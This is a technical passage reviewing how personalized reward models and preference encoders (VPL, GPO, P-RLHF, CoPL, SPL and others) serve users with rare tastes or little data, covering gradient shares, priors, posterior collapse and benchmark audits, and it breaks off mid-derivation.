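A user has rare preferences if few people in the training population would make the same choices. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measure this with a support rate. Let $a_{uv}$ be the fraction of user $u$'s recorded choices that user $v$ agrees with. In a population of $N$ users, the support rate of $u$ is the average of this fraction over everyone else:

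$$s_u = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{v \neq u} a_{uv}$$

A user with a low support rate can still have a lot of data, since they can make thousands of choices that almost nobody else shares. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found more users who were both very active and fond of niche items than expected by chance in three standard recommendation datasets.

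The predictor in the two-taste population failed rare users because it could only compute a linear function. More flexible predictors can still miss a rare preference because the training loss is an average, the output layer is narrow, or the prior favors common tastes.

### Small groups and the average loss

A reward model's training loss is an average over all recorded choices. Let the margin $m$ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. With the Bradley-Terry loss, each training step moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

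$$\sum_g p_g\, \mathbb{E}_g\big[(1-\sigma(m))\,\nabla_\theta m\big]$$

where $p_g$ is the share of the choices that come from group $g$. A group's influence therefore depends on its share of the data and on the factor $1-\sigma(m)$, which is large for choices the model gets wrong.

Suppose 5 percent of users prefer the response that everyone else rejects. All margins start at zero, so every choice has a factor of 0.5 and the rare group supplies 5 percent of the gradient. Once the common choice leads by two points, the factor is 0.12 for common users and 0.88 for rare ones, so the rare group's share rises to 28 percent. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, their contributions cancel when the lead reaches 2.94 points. The model then gives the common choice a probability of 95 percent, which is its share in the data, as in the result of Li and colleagues. If the model can tell the groups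 apart, it can raise one group's margins without lowering the other's, and training keeps correcting its errors on rare users because their factor is large.

A model therefore takes longer to learn a rare preference that contributes only a small share of the gradient, but it can still learn it. The delay matters when training is short or when the preference seldom comes up. Augenstein and colleagues average the gradients of a random sample of users at each step. They used 32 users per step for their non-personalized baseline, and at that sample size a preference shared by 1 percent of users is absent from about 72 percent of steps. Zhao, Ni and colleagues attribute unequal accuracy to the more frequent and consistent gradients from common preferences, but they do not measure the gradients.

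### Few directions for many tastes

In the on-device hypernetwork of Augenstein and colleagues, a bottleneck of width $k$ makes every adapter matrix a mixture of $k$ learned matrices:

$$M(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j(u)\, M_j$$

The hypernetwork can vary only the coefficients $c_j$ from user to user. If a user needs a change that no mixture of the $M_j$ can produce, the hypernetwork cannot output it, however much data they supply.

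Augenstein and colleagues compare choosing $k$ to deciding how many components to keep in a singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table by the few patterns that account for most of its variation. By this analogy, training would prioritize the matrices that capture the most variance among users' ideal adapters. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population and its ideal adapters lie at a distance $d$ from everyone else's, the difference contributes $p(1-p)d^2$ to that variance. A preference that divides the population in half contributes $0.25d^2$, and one that sets 5 percent apart contributes $0.0475d^2$. The rare group would have to be about 2.3 times as far from the others to get the same priority. The analogy is loose because the hypernetwork minimizes the loss on users' texts, not the unexplained variance among adapters.

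Augenstein and colleagues set $k$ to 16 in all their experiments, so the results do not show what happens when it changes. A larger $k$ would take up more space on the phone, because the number of parameters in the networks that produce the matrices grows almost in proportion to $k$. With rank-4 adapters for a one-billion-parameter model, these networks already have 13.5 million parameters.

The closest experiment penalized the absolute values of the coefficients, which encourages the hypernetwork to use fewer matrices. The task was to write product reviews in the user's style, scored by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's real review. With rank-32 adapters, the average score fell from 34.79 to 34.28, and the share of users who did better than with one common adapter fell from 87 to 74 percent. With rank-4 adapters, the scores were almost equal, at 34.08 and 34.03. However,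 the penalty replaced distillation, in which the hypernetwork learns to imitate a model that reads the user's examples in its prompt, so either change may have caused the drop in quality. Augenstein and colleagues expect their method to underserve an "iconoclastic" user, but they do not break down their results by how unusual users are.

Reward models show the effect of a narrow set of directions more clearly. *LoRe* (2025) represents each user by a few weights on a shared set of learned reward functions. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRe with a method that allows negative weights, using 60 simulated users, some of whom made opposite choices on 37 percent of the response pairs. With a single shared function, LoRe predicted 51 percent of held-out choices,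 because every user's weight is then 1 and everyone gets the same scores. The method with signed weights predicted 89 percent, because a negative weight reverses the ranking. LoRe also reached 89 percent with two functions.

LoRe failed because its family of adaptations was too small. Amortization was not a cause, since both methods fit the weights to each user by optimization.

### A prior centered on other people

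VPL penalizes the divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and a prior. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the version with a standard Gaussian prior, centered at zero. For one coordinate of the latent vector, an output with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ has the divergence

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big)$$

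With $s = 1$, a user one unit from the center incurs a penalty of 0.5 nats, and a user three units away incurs 4.5. Training can reduce the total penalty by placing the common taste near the center, though it need not lie there. If 95 percent of users share one position and the other 5 percent share another a fixed distance away, the total penalty is smallest when the common users are 19 times closer to the center than the rare ones.

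The penalty is strongest relative to the evidence when a user has supplied few choices. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, describe this problem for systems that keep each person's data on their own device. With few local examples, the divergence term dominates and the latent vector falls back to the prior. They replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of other users' encoder outputs:

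$$p^{(i)}(z) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}_j(z)$$

Each device $i$ learns its own weights $w_j$, so the prior can draw a user toward people with similar tastes instead of toward the overall center. This helps only if such people exist. Koo and colleagues tested the method on a dataset that contrasts helpfulness with harmlessness, so their results do not show how it would work for a taste that very few people share.

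In VPL's published language experiments, the explicit penalty had almost no effect because its weight $\beta$ was at most 0.0001, but an encoder can still fail to separate users. Kim and Kim reversed every choice a user had made to create a fictitious user with the opposite taste, and in some of their runs VPL's encoder gave both users practically the same distribution. On data with two or four types of preference, the types merged into one cluster in the latent space. Kim and Kim suggest that this happens because feedback is noisy and hard to compress, and because the reward model can predict most choices from the text of the responses alone. After such a collapse, all users get the same reward model, which reflects the more common taste where tastes conflict.

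As in the two-taste population, the same prior pulls the estimates from both exact and amortized inference toward it, so this pull is not in itself an amortization gap.

### Accuracy by support rate

Zhao, Ni and colleagues tested whether existing personalized reward models work less well for users with low support rates. They used two populations of simulated users to train VPL, GPO, P-RLHF and a reward model that receives no information about the user. All four models used Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters.

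The first population comes from the benchmark in *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt has eight responses from strong language models, and ten ready-made reward models scored every response. A simulated user is a set of weights on these ten scores. Zhao, Ni and colleagues created 100 users, each with 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs. A pair consists of the user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. The 15 users with the lowest support rates formed the minority.

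DSP (domain-specific preferences) has five responses to each prompt, four in the styles of business, academia, entertainment and literature, and one without a special style. Of the 500 users, 60 percent prefer the academic style, 25 percent prefer the business style, and 5 percent prefer each of the other three. In each pair, the rejected response is a random choice from the four styles the user does not prefer.

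| Percentage of choices predicted | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |

Every method predicted the majority's choices better than the minority's. A straight line fitted to individual Personal-LLM users' accuracy against their support rate has a slope of 0.80 for GPO, 0.74 for VPL and 0.52 for P-RLHF. With GPO, users whose support rate was 10 percentage points lower therefore had an accuracy about 8 points lower on average.

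Random guessing would yield 50 percent, so an accuracy of 31 percent on DSP's minority users means that the models often applied other users' preferences to them. A model that always ranked academic style first, business style second, and the three rare styles below them in some fixed order would be 25 percent accurate on these users, not far below VPL and GPO. Half of the responses that a minority user rejects are in one of the two common styles, and this model would get all of those pairs wrong. It would get half of the remaining pairs right on average.

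P-RLHF, which learns an embedding for every user ID, more than doubled accuracy on DSP for the minority and left it unchanged for the majority. It still made some large errors. For one user with literary taste, it scored a plain list about job hunting 3.8 points higher than the rhymed answer the user preferred.

The Personal-LLM figures cover only a few distinct sets of preferences. Zhao, Ni and colleagues drew the users' weights from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration parameter of 0.001. Zollo and colleagues, who used values from 0.01 to 0.1, warn that users cluster tightly around the ten reward models if the parameter is too low. At 0.001, almost every user nearly matches a single reward model, with about ten users per model. The 15 minority users probably represent one or two reward models that often disagree with the rest, and the results could differ if another model were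 in the minority. With 300 minority test pairs, sampling error alone is about three percentage points, so the difference between VPL and no personalization is inconclusive, while GPO's 34 percent is well outside that range.

### One minority user among eight

Dong and colleagues define a minority user differently, as a user who agrees with the majority vote on fewer than half of the pairs. They looked for such users in three datasets. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences on expertise, informativeness and style, and each agrees with the majority vote 51 to 59 percent of the time. In TL;DR, five human annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and they agree with the majority vote 81 to 87 percent of the time. Only Personal-LLM, here with eight reward models as its users, contains a clear minority user, one that agrees with the majority vote 33 percent of the time.

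The accuracies on Personal-LLM were:

| Method | Minority user | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| User ID written into the prompt | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| VPL | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| P-RLHF | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Separate reward model per user | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| GPO | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that separate reward models preserve the minority user's preferences and that P-RLHF does so only in part. This fits the idea that sharing parameters harms unusual users, but GPO's results do not. GPO, a predictor, worked better for the minority user than a separate model did. It failed for two other users, predicting their choices with accuracies of 0.46 and 0.49, which is worse than chance.

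VPL's accuracy matches the non-personalized model's to two decimal places for all eight users. The posterior collapse that Kim and Kim observed would produce this pattern.

On versions of the same benchmark, GPO had the highest accuracy for the minority user in one audit and the lowest for minority users in the other. The minority's share of the population is unlikely to explain this, since it was similar in both audits (one user in eight and 15 in 100). The amount of data per user is a more likely reason. Dong and colleagues' dataset had 333,000 choices for eight users, while Zhao, Ni and colleagues gave each user 20 training pairs. The audits also used different base models and formed pairs in different ways.

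### How much of the loss comes from amortization

The strongest sign that prediction does harm comes from DSP. P-RLHF, which optimizes an embedding for each user, correctly predicted 70 percent of the minority's choices, compared with 31 and 34 percent for the two methods that predict the user adaptation. The errors were also avoidable, because the minority's choices contain a pattern that a model can learn. When Zhao, Ni and colleagues continued training on minority data alone, accuracy for these users rose to 86.7 percent on Personal-LLM and 82.7 percent on DSP. This approach pools data from many users and requires someone to sort them into groups, so it cannot replace fitting each user separately on 20 pairs.

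But the methods differ in more than whether they predict or optimize the embeddings. They also differ in architecture, in the number of trainable parameters and in how much of the text's style reaches the trainable part. In their original forms, only P-RLHF trains the language model, while VPL and GPO work from fixed text embeddings. The order is reversed in the audit by Dong and colleagues, with GPO well ahead of P-RLHF for the minority user. If amortization were the decisive factor, the optimized embeddings should have performed better both times.

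On DSP, the model without personalization did as badly for minority users as VPL and GPO did. Those users would have benefited from working adaptation, but VPL and GPO seem to have hardly personalized at all. GPO's result on Personal-LLM looks more like a different fault, in which a predictor adapts well to common users and badly to rare ones, because minority accuracy fell 23 points below the non-personalized baseline while majority accuracy rose one point.

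A clean comparison would hold the base model, the family of adaptations and each user's data fixed. It would compute each user's adaptation twice, once with the predictor and once by optimization with a prior learned from the same population, and compare their losses on the same held-out choices. Errors from a narrow family or from the prior would appear in both versions and cancel out, so if the difference grew as the support rate fell, amortization would be the cause. Both adaptations would use the same reward model, so the comparison would miss any damage to that model, such as poor scores for literary prose because few training users liked it.

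Rarity also has to vary independently of taste. On DSP, the rare styles were always entertainment, literature and the unstyled response, which may be harder to recognize. Changing how common each style is, so that literary users make up 5 percent of one training population and 60 percent of another, would separate the effect of rarity from the effect of a style being hard to recognize. Neither audit does this, and neither compares predicted and fitted adaptations within one family.

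### Real users

Simulated users never contradict themselves, whereas Dong and colleagues estimate that the consistency of human choices is probably at most 0.9. Zollo and colleagues say that their simulated users are not meant to represent human behavior faithfully. Evidence from real people is less clear than evidence from simulated users.

Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a part shared by the population and a personal part, and fitted both by optimization. Their two datasets were PRISM, which records the choices of people from 75 countries among chatbot responses, and Community Alignment, which has participants from five countries. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On both datasets, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

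An artificial preference was added to the PRISM data, with half of the users for it and half against, to test whether the method could detect personal tastes. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83. The method would therefore have detected strong preferences of this kind, but weaker ones, or ones that are not a single direction in the embedding space, could have been missed. With this family of adaptations and these data, per-user fitting has no advantage over a shared model, so there is no gain from fitting that a predictor could fail to reproduce.

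Errors in data preparation can also make personalization look successful. The code released with LoRe formatted chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy on PRISM fell from about 0.98 to 0.59.

*P-GenRM* (2026) provides some evidence against a penalty for small groups. Its language model reads a user's past choices, writes an analysis of their preferences and scores responses accordingly, without optimizing anything for that user. On a version of PRISM filtered for disagreement, the model's accuracy was 65.3 percent over all examples and 65.2 percent when each group of similar users counted equally. The groups ranged from 18 to 930 examples, so poor results in the small ones would have lowered the second figure. But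 a small group can agree with the majority on most pairs, and the system that sorted users into groups was part of the method being tested. Measuring accuracy by support rate would be a more direct check.

In the same tests, VPL and GPO predicted 58.3 and 57.3 percent of choices on PRISM with an eight-billion-parameter model, while an ordinary reward model without personal information predicted 63.3 percent. The reward model was trained on the unfiltered data, which may have given it an advantage. Still, the results suggest that these predictors can do worse than the non-personalized baseline for the average real user, not only for users with rare tastes.

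### Unusual tastes in recommender systems

Researchers have studied recommender systems using real user behavior for longer. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) divided users of music, film and anime services into three groups by their interest in popular items. Prediction errors were largest for the group least interested in popular items, in all three datasets and with both algorithms, and the differences were statistically significant. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists other studies that found recommender systems served users unequally depending on their preferences, language, gender or age.

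This is evidence that users with rare tastes get worse service, but it is weak evidence about amortization. Many recommenders fit a separate vector for each user but learn about items from everyone's ratings. If only a dozen people have rated a film, the system has little data on that film, and fitting a user's vector better does not change this. The same problem arises for a language model if its reward model was trained on few judgments about rhymed career advice.

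Better service for unusual users also need not come at the expense of others. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users* found that data from active users with niche tastes were especially valuable for improving recommendations to mainstream users as well. A provider that drops these people from its training data as outliers may therefore make the predictor worse for everyone.

### Rare cases and memorization

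*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason not to smooth over rare cases. It models each class of data as a mixture of a few common subpopulations and a long tail of rare ones. If a subpopulation makes up one part in $n$ of the data, a training set of $n$ examples has about a 37 percent chance of containing exactly one example from it, and about the same chance of containing none. In a long-tailed distribution, such rare subpopulations together make up a substantial part of future data.

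A learner cannot tell whether a single odd example represents a rare subpopulation or a labeling mistake. If it represents a rare subpopulation, a learner that ignores it will also get future cases from that subpopulation wrong. Feldman shows that an algorithm's expected error rises with the number of such isolated examples it fails to fit. An algorithm close to the optimum therefore has to memorize their labels, even though some are mistakes. Memorization is unnecessary for common subpopulations and can do harm, because the learner can infer the right label from other examples.

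In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this by estimating how much the presence of each training example affects accuracy on each test example, using random subsets of the training data to reduce computation. They found significant benefits from memorization on several standard benchmarks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features. In personalization, this might mean a user with two unusual habits that appeared only separately in the predictor's training data.

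*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists the main assumptions the result depends on: rare subpopulations must make up a significant part of the data (perhaps 5 to 10 percent), mistakes must be infrequent, and the learner must be unable to distinguish an unusual example from a mistake. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) contrasts Feldman's setup with theories in which each class has only one noisy subpopulation. In that setting, a learner can reach the lowest error without memorizing rare noisy examples.

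For a predictor of user adaptations, an isolated example is a training user with few or no similar users. To memorize this user, the predictor must learn an output for their profile that differs from its outputs for neighboring profiles. The next user of the same kind then gets that output too. A bottleneck reduces the predictor's capacity for such exceptions, and the input noise that Shu and colleagues used to improve encoders removes them by averaging over neighboring profiles.

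A predictor has to take this risk less often when each user supplies more choices. One unusual answer is weak evidence of a rare taste, as in the two-taste population, but the evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose everyone contradicts their own taste in 10 percent of their choices, and the two tastes conflict on 20 pairs. A user with the common taste then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of picking the response favored by the rare taste on more than half of those pairs. With that much data, a predictor need not mistake a rare taste for noise.

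## Users with little data

A sparse user is someone who has supplied few examples, whatever their preferences. Every user starts out sparse. Per-user fitting works badly at this stage, but a predictor can use other people's data to fill in what is missing. *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (2018) gives this as a reason for replacing a recommender's separate parameters for each user with one shared encoder, which reuses patterns of similarity learned from earlier users. The risk is that the less a person has supplied, the more their prediction depends on what other people want.

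The two-taste population from the amortization gap example shows both effects. The table gives the difference in expected squared error between the best straight-line predictor for each number of answers and a fit that takes the user's mean answer as their taste. Negative values mean the predictor has the lower error.

| Answers per user | All users | Common taste | Rare taste |
|---|---|---|---|
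| 1 | -0.84 | -0.97 | +1.57 |
| 5 | -0.10 | -0.15 | +0.80 |
| 20 | -0.01 | -0.02 | +0.14 |

Prediction helps the average user most when they have given only one answer, but that is also when it most harms users with the rare taste. Not all of that harm comes from amortization, since exact inference also gets these users wrong after one answer.

### When borrowing from other users helps

Dong and colleagues tested how well reward models adapt to new users on Personal-LLM, with 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs per user. They compared GPO, which takes the pairs as input in a forward pass, with two alternatives. One used the reward model of the existing user with the most similar preferences. The other fine-tuned the non-personalized reward model in a single pass through the new user's pairs. GPO clearly beat both and came close to separate reward models trained on the full 100,000 samples. The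 similar user's reward model was only marginally better than no personalization.

The fine-tuning baseline was weak because one pass through 30 pairs changes a large model very little. Real people are also less consistent than these simulated users, so 30 of their pairs would contain less information. "Close" results may still differ by several points. On the eight users in the training data, GPO averaged about 72 percent and separate models averaged about 81.

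A more explicit way of borrowing is to look for people who judged the same responses. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) build a graph in which every user and every response is a node. A positive link connects a user to each response they chose, and a negative link connects them to each response they rejected. A graph neural network gives every node an embedding and repeatedly updates it from the embeddings of its neighbors. Leaving out some interaction terms, the update for user $u$ is

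$$e_u \leftarrow \psi\Big(W_0 e_u + \sum_{r\ \text{chosen}} \alpha_{ur} W_1 e_r + \sum_{r\ \text{rejected}} \beta_{ur} W_2 e_r\Big)$$

where $\psi$ is a nonlinear function, the $W$ are learned matrices, and $\alpha_{ur}$ and $\beta_{ur}$ reduce the influence of nodes with many links. Responses update their embeddings from users in the same way. After two rounds, a user's embedding contains information from people who judged the same responses, and further rounds reach people with whom the user has no response in common. The inner product of a user's and a response's embedding is the predicted score $s_{u,r}$, and training fits these scores to the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. A language model with several LoRA adapters then serves as the reward model for new text, and the user's embedding determines which adapter it uses.

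A new user $u^*$ gets a weighted average of existing embeddings:

$$e_{u^*} = \sum_u w_u e_u, \qquad w_u \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{(a \succ b)} \log \sigma(s_{u,a} - s_{u,b})\Big)$$

The first sum runs over users who liked at least one of the responses that $u^*$ liked, and the second over the choices of $u^*$. An existing user gets more weight if their embedding makes the new user's choices more probable. When the temperature $\kappa$ is 1, this is Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over these neighbors. The method requires no optimization for the new user.

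Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 users from the UltraFeedback data. In one population, half the users valued helpfulness and half honesty, and each made eight choices. The other population had four types of user, and each user made 16 choices. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly for 100 new users, with a two-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Two types, 8 choices | Four types, 16 choices |
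|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| VPL | 60.8 | 54.0 |
| CoPL | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| One reward model per type, told each user's type | 64.7 | 61.3 |

With four types, CoPL matched the reward models that received each user's true type. Choi and colleagues also fitted the new user's embedding by optimization, using the same reward model and the same 16 choices. Optimization reached 59.2 percent and the weighted average reached 61.6, a per-user gap of −2.4 points. Even an unweighted average of the neighbors reached 59.9. The optimizer had no prior learned from the population, so the result mainly shows how much such a prior helps a user with little data.

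CoPL depends on people judging the same responses. In the two-type population, all users drew their pairs from a set of 25,993, so about three users judged each pair, and a new user with eight choices shared pairs with about 25 other users. In ordinary conversations, a model writes a new response for each person, so there would be almost no overlap. A provider would have to show new users a common set of questions, and choosing those questions well is a separate problem. The weighted average also cannot produce an embedding outside the range of the existing embeddings.

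Most of the remaining errors in this experiment came from judging the responses, not from inferring the user's taste. In the four-type population, the graph network predicted 90 percent of known users' choices on new pairs made up of responses already in the graph. The language model, which has to judge a response from its text, predicted 63 percent. A better estimate of the user's taste would not correct the errors a reward model makes because it cannot identify the more honest response.

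VPL also personalized less than its average accuracy suggests. Among known users in the two-type population, it predicted 72.7 percent of choices on pairs where the two types agreed and 50.3 percent, about chance, on pairs where they disagreed, so it had learned the preferences the types shared but not how they differed.

### Sparse inputs and the training of encoders

Sparse data have long been a problem for encoders. Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017), in *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, trained VAEs on text and film ratings, where each case has nonzero values for only a few of many thousands of features. For example, a person may have rated 20 films out of a large catalog. They found that the usual joint training of encoder and model underfits, so the model describes even the training data poorly, and that the underfitting gets worse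 as the data get sparser.

They propose two explanations. The first is that the encoder starts training with random weights, so its latent vectors are poor, and the shared model that learns from them can settle into a bad solution before the encoder improves. The second is that the encoder has to learn what every feature implies about a case but sees most features only rarely. For example, an obscure film may reveal more about a person's taste than a hit, but the encoder has few examples from which to learn this.

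To address the first problem, Krishnan and colleagues used the encoder's output as a starting point and improved it by gradient ascent, with 100 steps per document or 50 per film viewer, before each update of the shared model. For the second, they increased the weight of rare features in the encoder's input. If $x_{dv}$ is the number of times word $v$ occurs in document $d$, the encoder receives

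$$\tilde{x}_{dv} = x_{dv} \log \frac{D}{D_v}$$

rescaled to a standard length, where $D$ is the number of documents and $D_v$ the number that contain the word. A word found in half of all documents gets a weight of 0.69, and one found in a thousandth of them gets 6.9.

The reweighted inputs almost always improved the model. Optimizing the latent vectors further at test time always tightened the likelihood bound, often by a wide margin, so an amortization gap remained even after long training. Optimization during training helped more on Wikipedia than on a collection of news articles, but Wikipedia was both sparser and larger, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of sparsity. The extra optimization did little for a linear model. Krishnan and colleagues also saw less benefit on data that were not sparse, which fits earlier work that found no improvement on handwritten digits.

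Later work built on the idea of improving the encoder's first guess. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018) trains a network to make the improvements. The network takes the gradients of the current estimate and outputs a better one, several times in a row. *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018) starts ordinary optimization from the encoder's output and warns, like Krishnan and colleagues, that updating the shared model on poor latent vectors can hinder its learning. According to *Amortized Variational Inference: A Systematic Review* (2022), this semi-amortized method reduced the gap and avoided posterior collapse but required extra computation for every new case. The review also describes a 2021 method that needs only one forward pass because it treats the encoder's error as random noise.

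### How a model learns to ignore its users

Underfitting becomes posterior collapse when the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every user and the model does not use that output. This can happen in a personalized reward model such as VPL.

1. Early in training, the latent vector $z$ contains little usable information about the user. The reward model can already learn from the text which responses most people prefer.
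2. The system draws $z$ at random from the encoder's Gaussian, so any use of $z$ adds noise to the scores. Training therefore reduces the reward model's dependence on $z$.
3. The encoder receives its training signal through the reward model. Once the scores hardly change with $z$, almost no signal about the users' choices reaches the encoder.
4. The KL penalty still acts on the encoder and pulls its output toward the prior. When the two are equal, $z$ is pure noise, and the reward model does best by ignoring it.

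A small example shows why training can get stuck. Suppose each user has a taste $t$ of +1 or -1 and always follows it on $n$ pairs that divide the two groups. The encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $ct$ and variance 1, and the reward model adds $az$ to the difference between the two scores. Training has to learn $a$ and $c$. When both are small, the objective for one user is, apart from a constant, approximately

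$$n\Big(\frac{ac}{2} - \frac{a^2}{8}\Big) - \frac{\beta c^2}{2}$$

The gradient is $n(c/2 - a/4)$ for $a$ and $na/2 - \beta c$ for $c$. Both gradients are zero when $a$ and $c$ are zero. Training doesn't push the reward model to use $z$ until the encoder puts information into it, and doesn't push the encoder to do that until the reward model uses $z$.

Whether training can leave this state depends on $n$ and $\beta$. If $\beta$ is greater than $n$, any small step away from zero lowers the objective, so the collapsed state is stable. If $\beta$ is smaller, steps in the right direction raise the objective, but the force behind them is proportional to $n$. A user contributes very little to this force if their few choices mostly concern pairs on which everyone agrees, and even less if their choices are inconsistent.

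In this example, a penalty as small as VPL's could not make the collapsed state stable. Yet Kim and Kim observed collapse with $\beta$ between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. They measured it by active units, the share of latent dimensions whose mean varies noticeably between users. In the two-type population, VPL had no active units at the smallest of three penalties and about 90 percent at the middle one. With four types, it had none at any of the three. Reducing the penalty therefore does not reliably prevent collapse. One possible reason is that the optimizer, AdamW, normalizes its steps by the size of recent gradients. If the penalty supplies the only gradient left, even a very small one can move the encoder all the way to the prior.

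### Reversing a user's choices

An encoder that has learned anything about preferences should change its output when someone reverses all of a user's choices. Kim and Kim first tried this swap test on *Pets*, a simple dataset in which two types of user agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about dogs and cats. With a three-billion-parameter model, reversing the choices roughly flipped the sign of the latent vector's mean and left its variance unchanged. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it changed neither. VPL predicted 99.7 percent of choices with the smaller model and 75.3 percent with the larger.

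Another check was to replace the user's latent vector with a random draw from the prior. In collapsed runs, this barely changed the probability the model assigned to the user's choices.

Passing the swap test does not show that personalization works. The encoder's output may change without the reward model making good use of it. The reversed user is also unusual, preferring the worse response even where nearly everyone agrees on which is better. An encoder might react to this and still miss the differences between real users.

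Swap-guided preference learning (SPL), which Kim and Kim published in March 2026, turns the test into a training objective. Let $\mu$ and $\ell$ be the mean and log-variance for a user, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ those for the reversed user. SPL adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{guide} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu')\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell')\big)\Big]$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\eta$ is a weight. The loss is zero if the two means point in opposite directions and the two log-variances in the same direction.

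SPL also passes $z$ through two invertible transformations that shift and rescale it, so the result need not follow a Gaussian distribution. The part of the encoder's output that changes sign under reversal controls the shift, and the part that stays the same controls the scale. The reward model then uses the result to rescale and shift each response's embedding, whereas VPL joins $z$ to that embedding.

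| Percentage of choices predicted | Two types, 3B model | Two types, 8B model | Four types, 3B model | Four types, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 62.3 | 62.6 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| VPL | 62.4 | 62.7 | 57.0 | 57.1 |
| SPL | 63.3 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 62.2 |

With two types, most of VPL's latent dimensions were active in these runs, but it was no more accurate than a model without personalization. A low count of active units can therefore indicate a collapse, but a high count doesn't show that the personalization is useful. With four types, SPL was about five points more accurate than VPL using the same choices. The choices must have contained information that VPL failed to use, so its errors here came partly from training, not only from a lack of data. SPL with the smaller model still reached 61.4 percent accuracy when a quarter of the choices were reversed at random.

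The swap loss accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding it to VPL raised accuracy on four types from 57.0 to 57.6 percent with the smaller model. Removing it from the full system lowered accuracy from 61.6 to 58.5 percent with the smaller model, but only from 62.2 to 62.1 percent with the larger one. The transformations and the new way of using $z$ matter at least as much.

The encoder received up to eight pairs per user in the default experiments. With two to four pairs, SPL correctly predicted 58.1 percent of choices on four types, compared with 56.9 percent for both VPL and the model without personalization. Preventing collapse still helped, but most of the gain disappeared. VPL had more active units with fewer pairs than in the default setting, but this did not improve its accuracy.

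### Small datasets on separate devices

Collapse is a particular risk in federated learning, in which each person's data stay on their own device, or client, and a server combines only the trained parameters and summary statistics. Koo and colleagues (May 2026) simulated this setup with 10, 50 and 100 clients, and each client had less data when there were more of them. Half held only comparisons about helpfulness, and the other half held only comparisons about harmlessness.

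They compared three approaches: a single shared model, VPL with a standard Gaussian prior, and their own method, whose prior is a mixture of other clients' distributions. Their method also sorts clients into groups of equal size and pulls each client's latent vector toward a prototype for its group. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they measured how often each approach's responses beat those of an untrained baseline.

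With a two-billion-parameter model, going from 10 to 100 clients lowered the win rate on helpfulness from 66.8 to 53.3 percent for VPL and from 73.2 to 60.2 percent for the new method. Both lost about 13 points and the shared model lost 11, so most of the decline cannot come from a collapse specific to VPL. The server also updated from a smaller share of the clients in each round when there were more of them, which may have contributed. On harmlessness, the new method lost only 4 points, while VPL lost 9.

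A test on clients that took no part in training is more informative about prediction. The server kept all weights fixed, and the encoder inferred each new client's latent vector from that client's data.

| Win rate, percent | Helpfulness, known clients | Helpfulness, new clients | Harmlessness, known clients | Harmlessness, new clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 46.4 | 47.3 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
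| VPL, Gaussian prior | 56.2 | 49.3 | 83.8 | 75.2 |
| Mixture prior and prototypes | 65.3 | 63.2 | 94.3 | 91.2 |

VPL lost most of its advantage on new clients and did worse on harmlessness than the shared model. The mixture prior and prototypes prevented this, but the test was favorable to them because it had two tastes and they used two prototypes. A client with a third taste would be pulled toward one of the prototypes, especially if it had few examples.

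### What pooling loses

An encoder that has not collapsed still has to combine a user's examples into a summary of fixed size, and Young (May 2026) calculates what this costs as the number of examples $n$ grows. The analysis uses a neural process whose latent vector $z$ has a Gaussian posterior. If each example $i$ has a feature vector $w_i$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the correct posterior covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

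$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i w_i^\top$$

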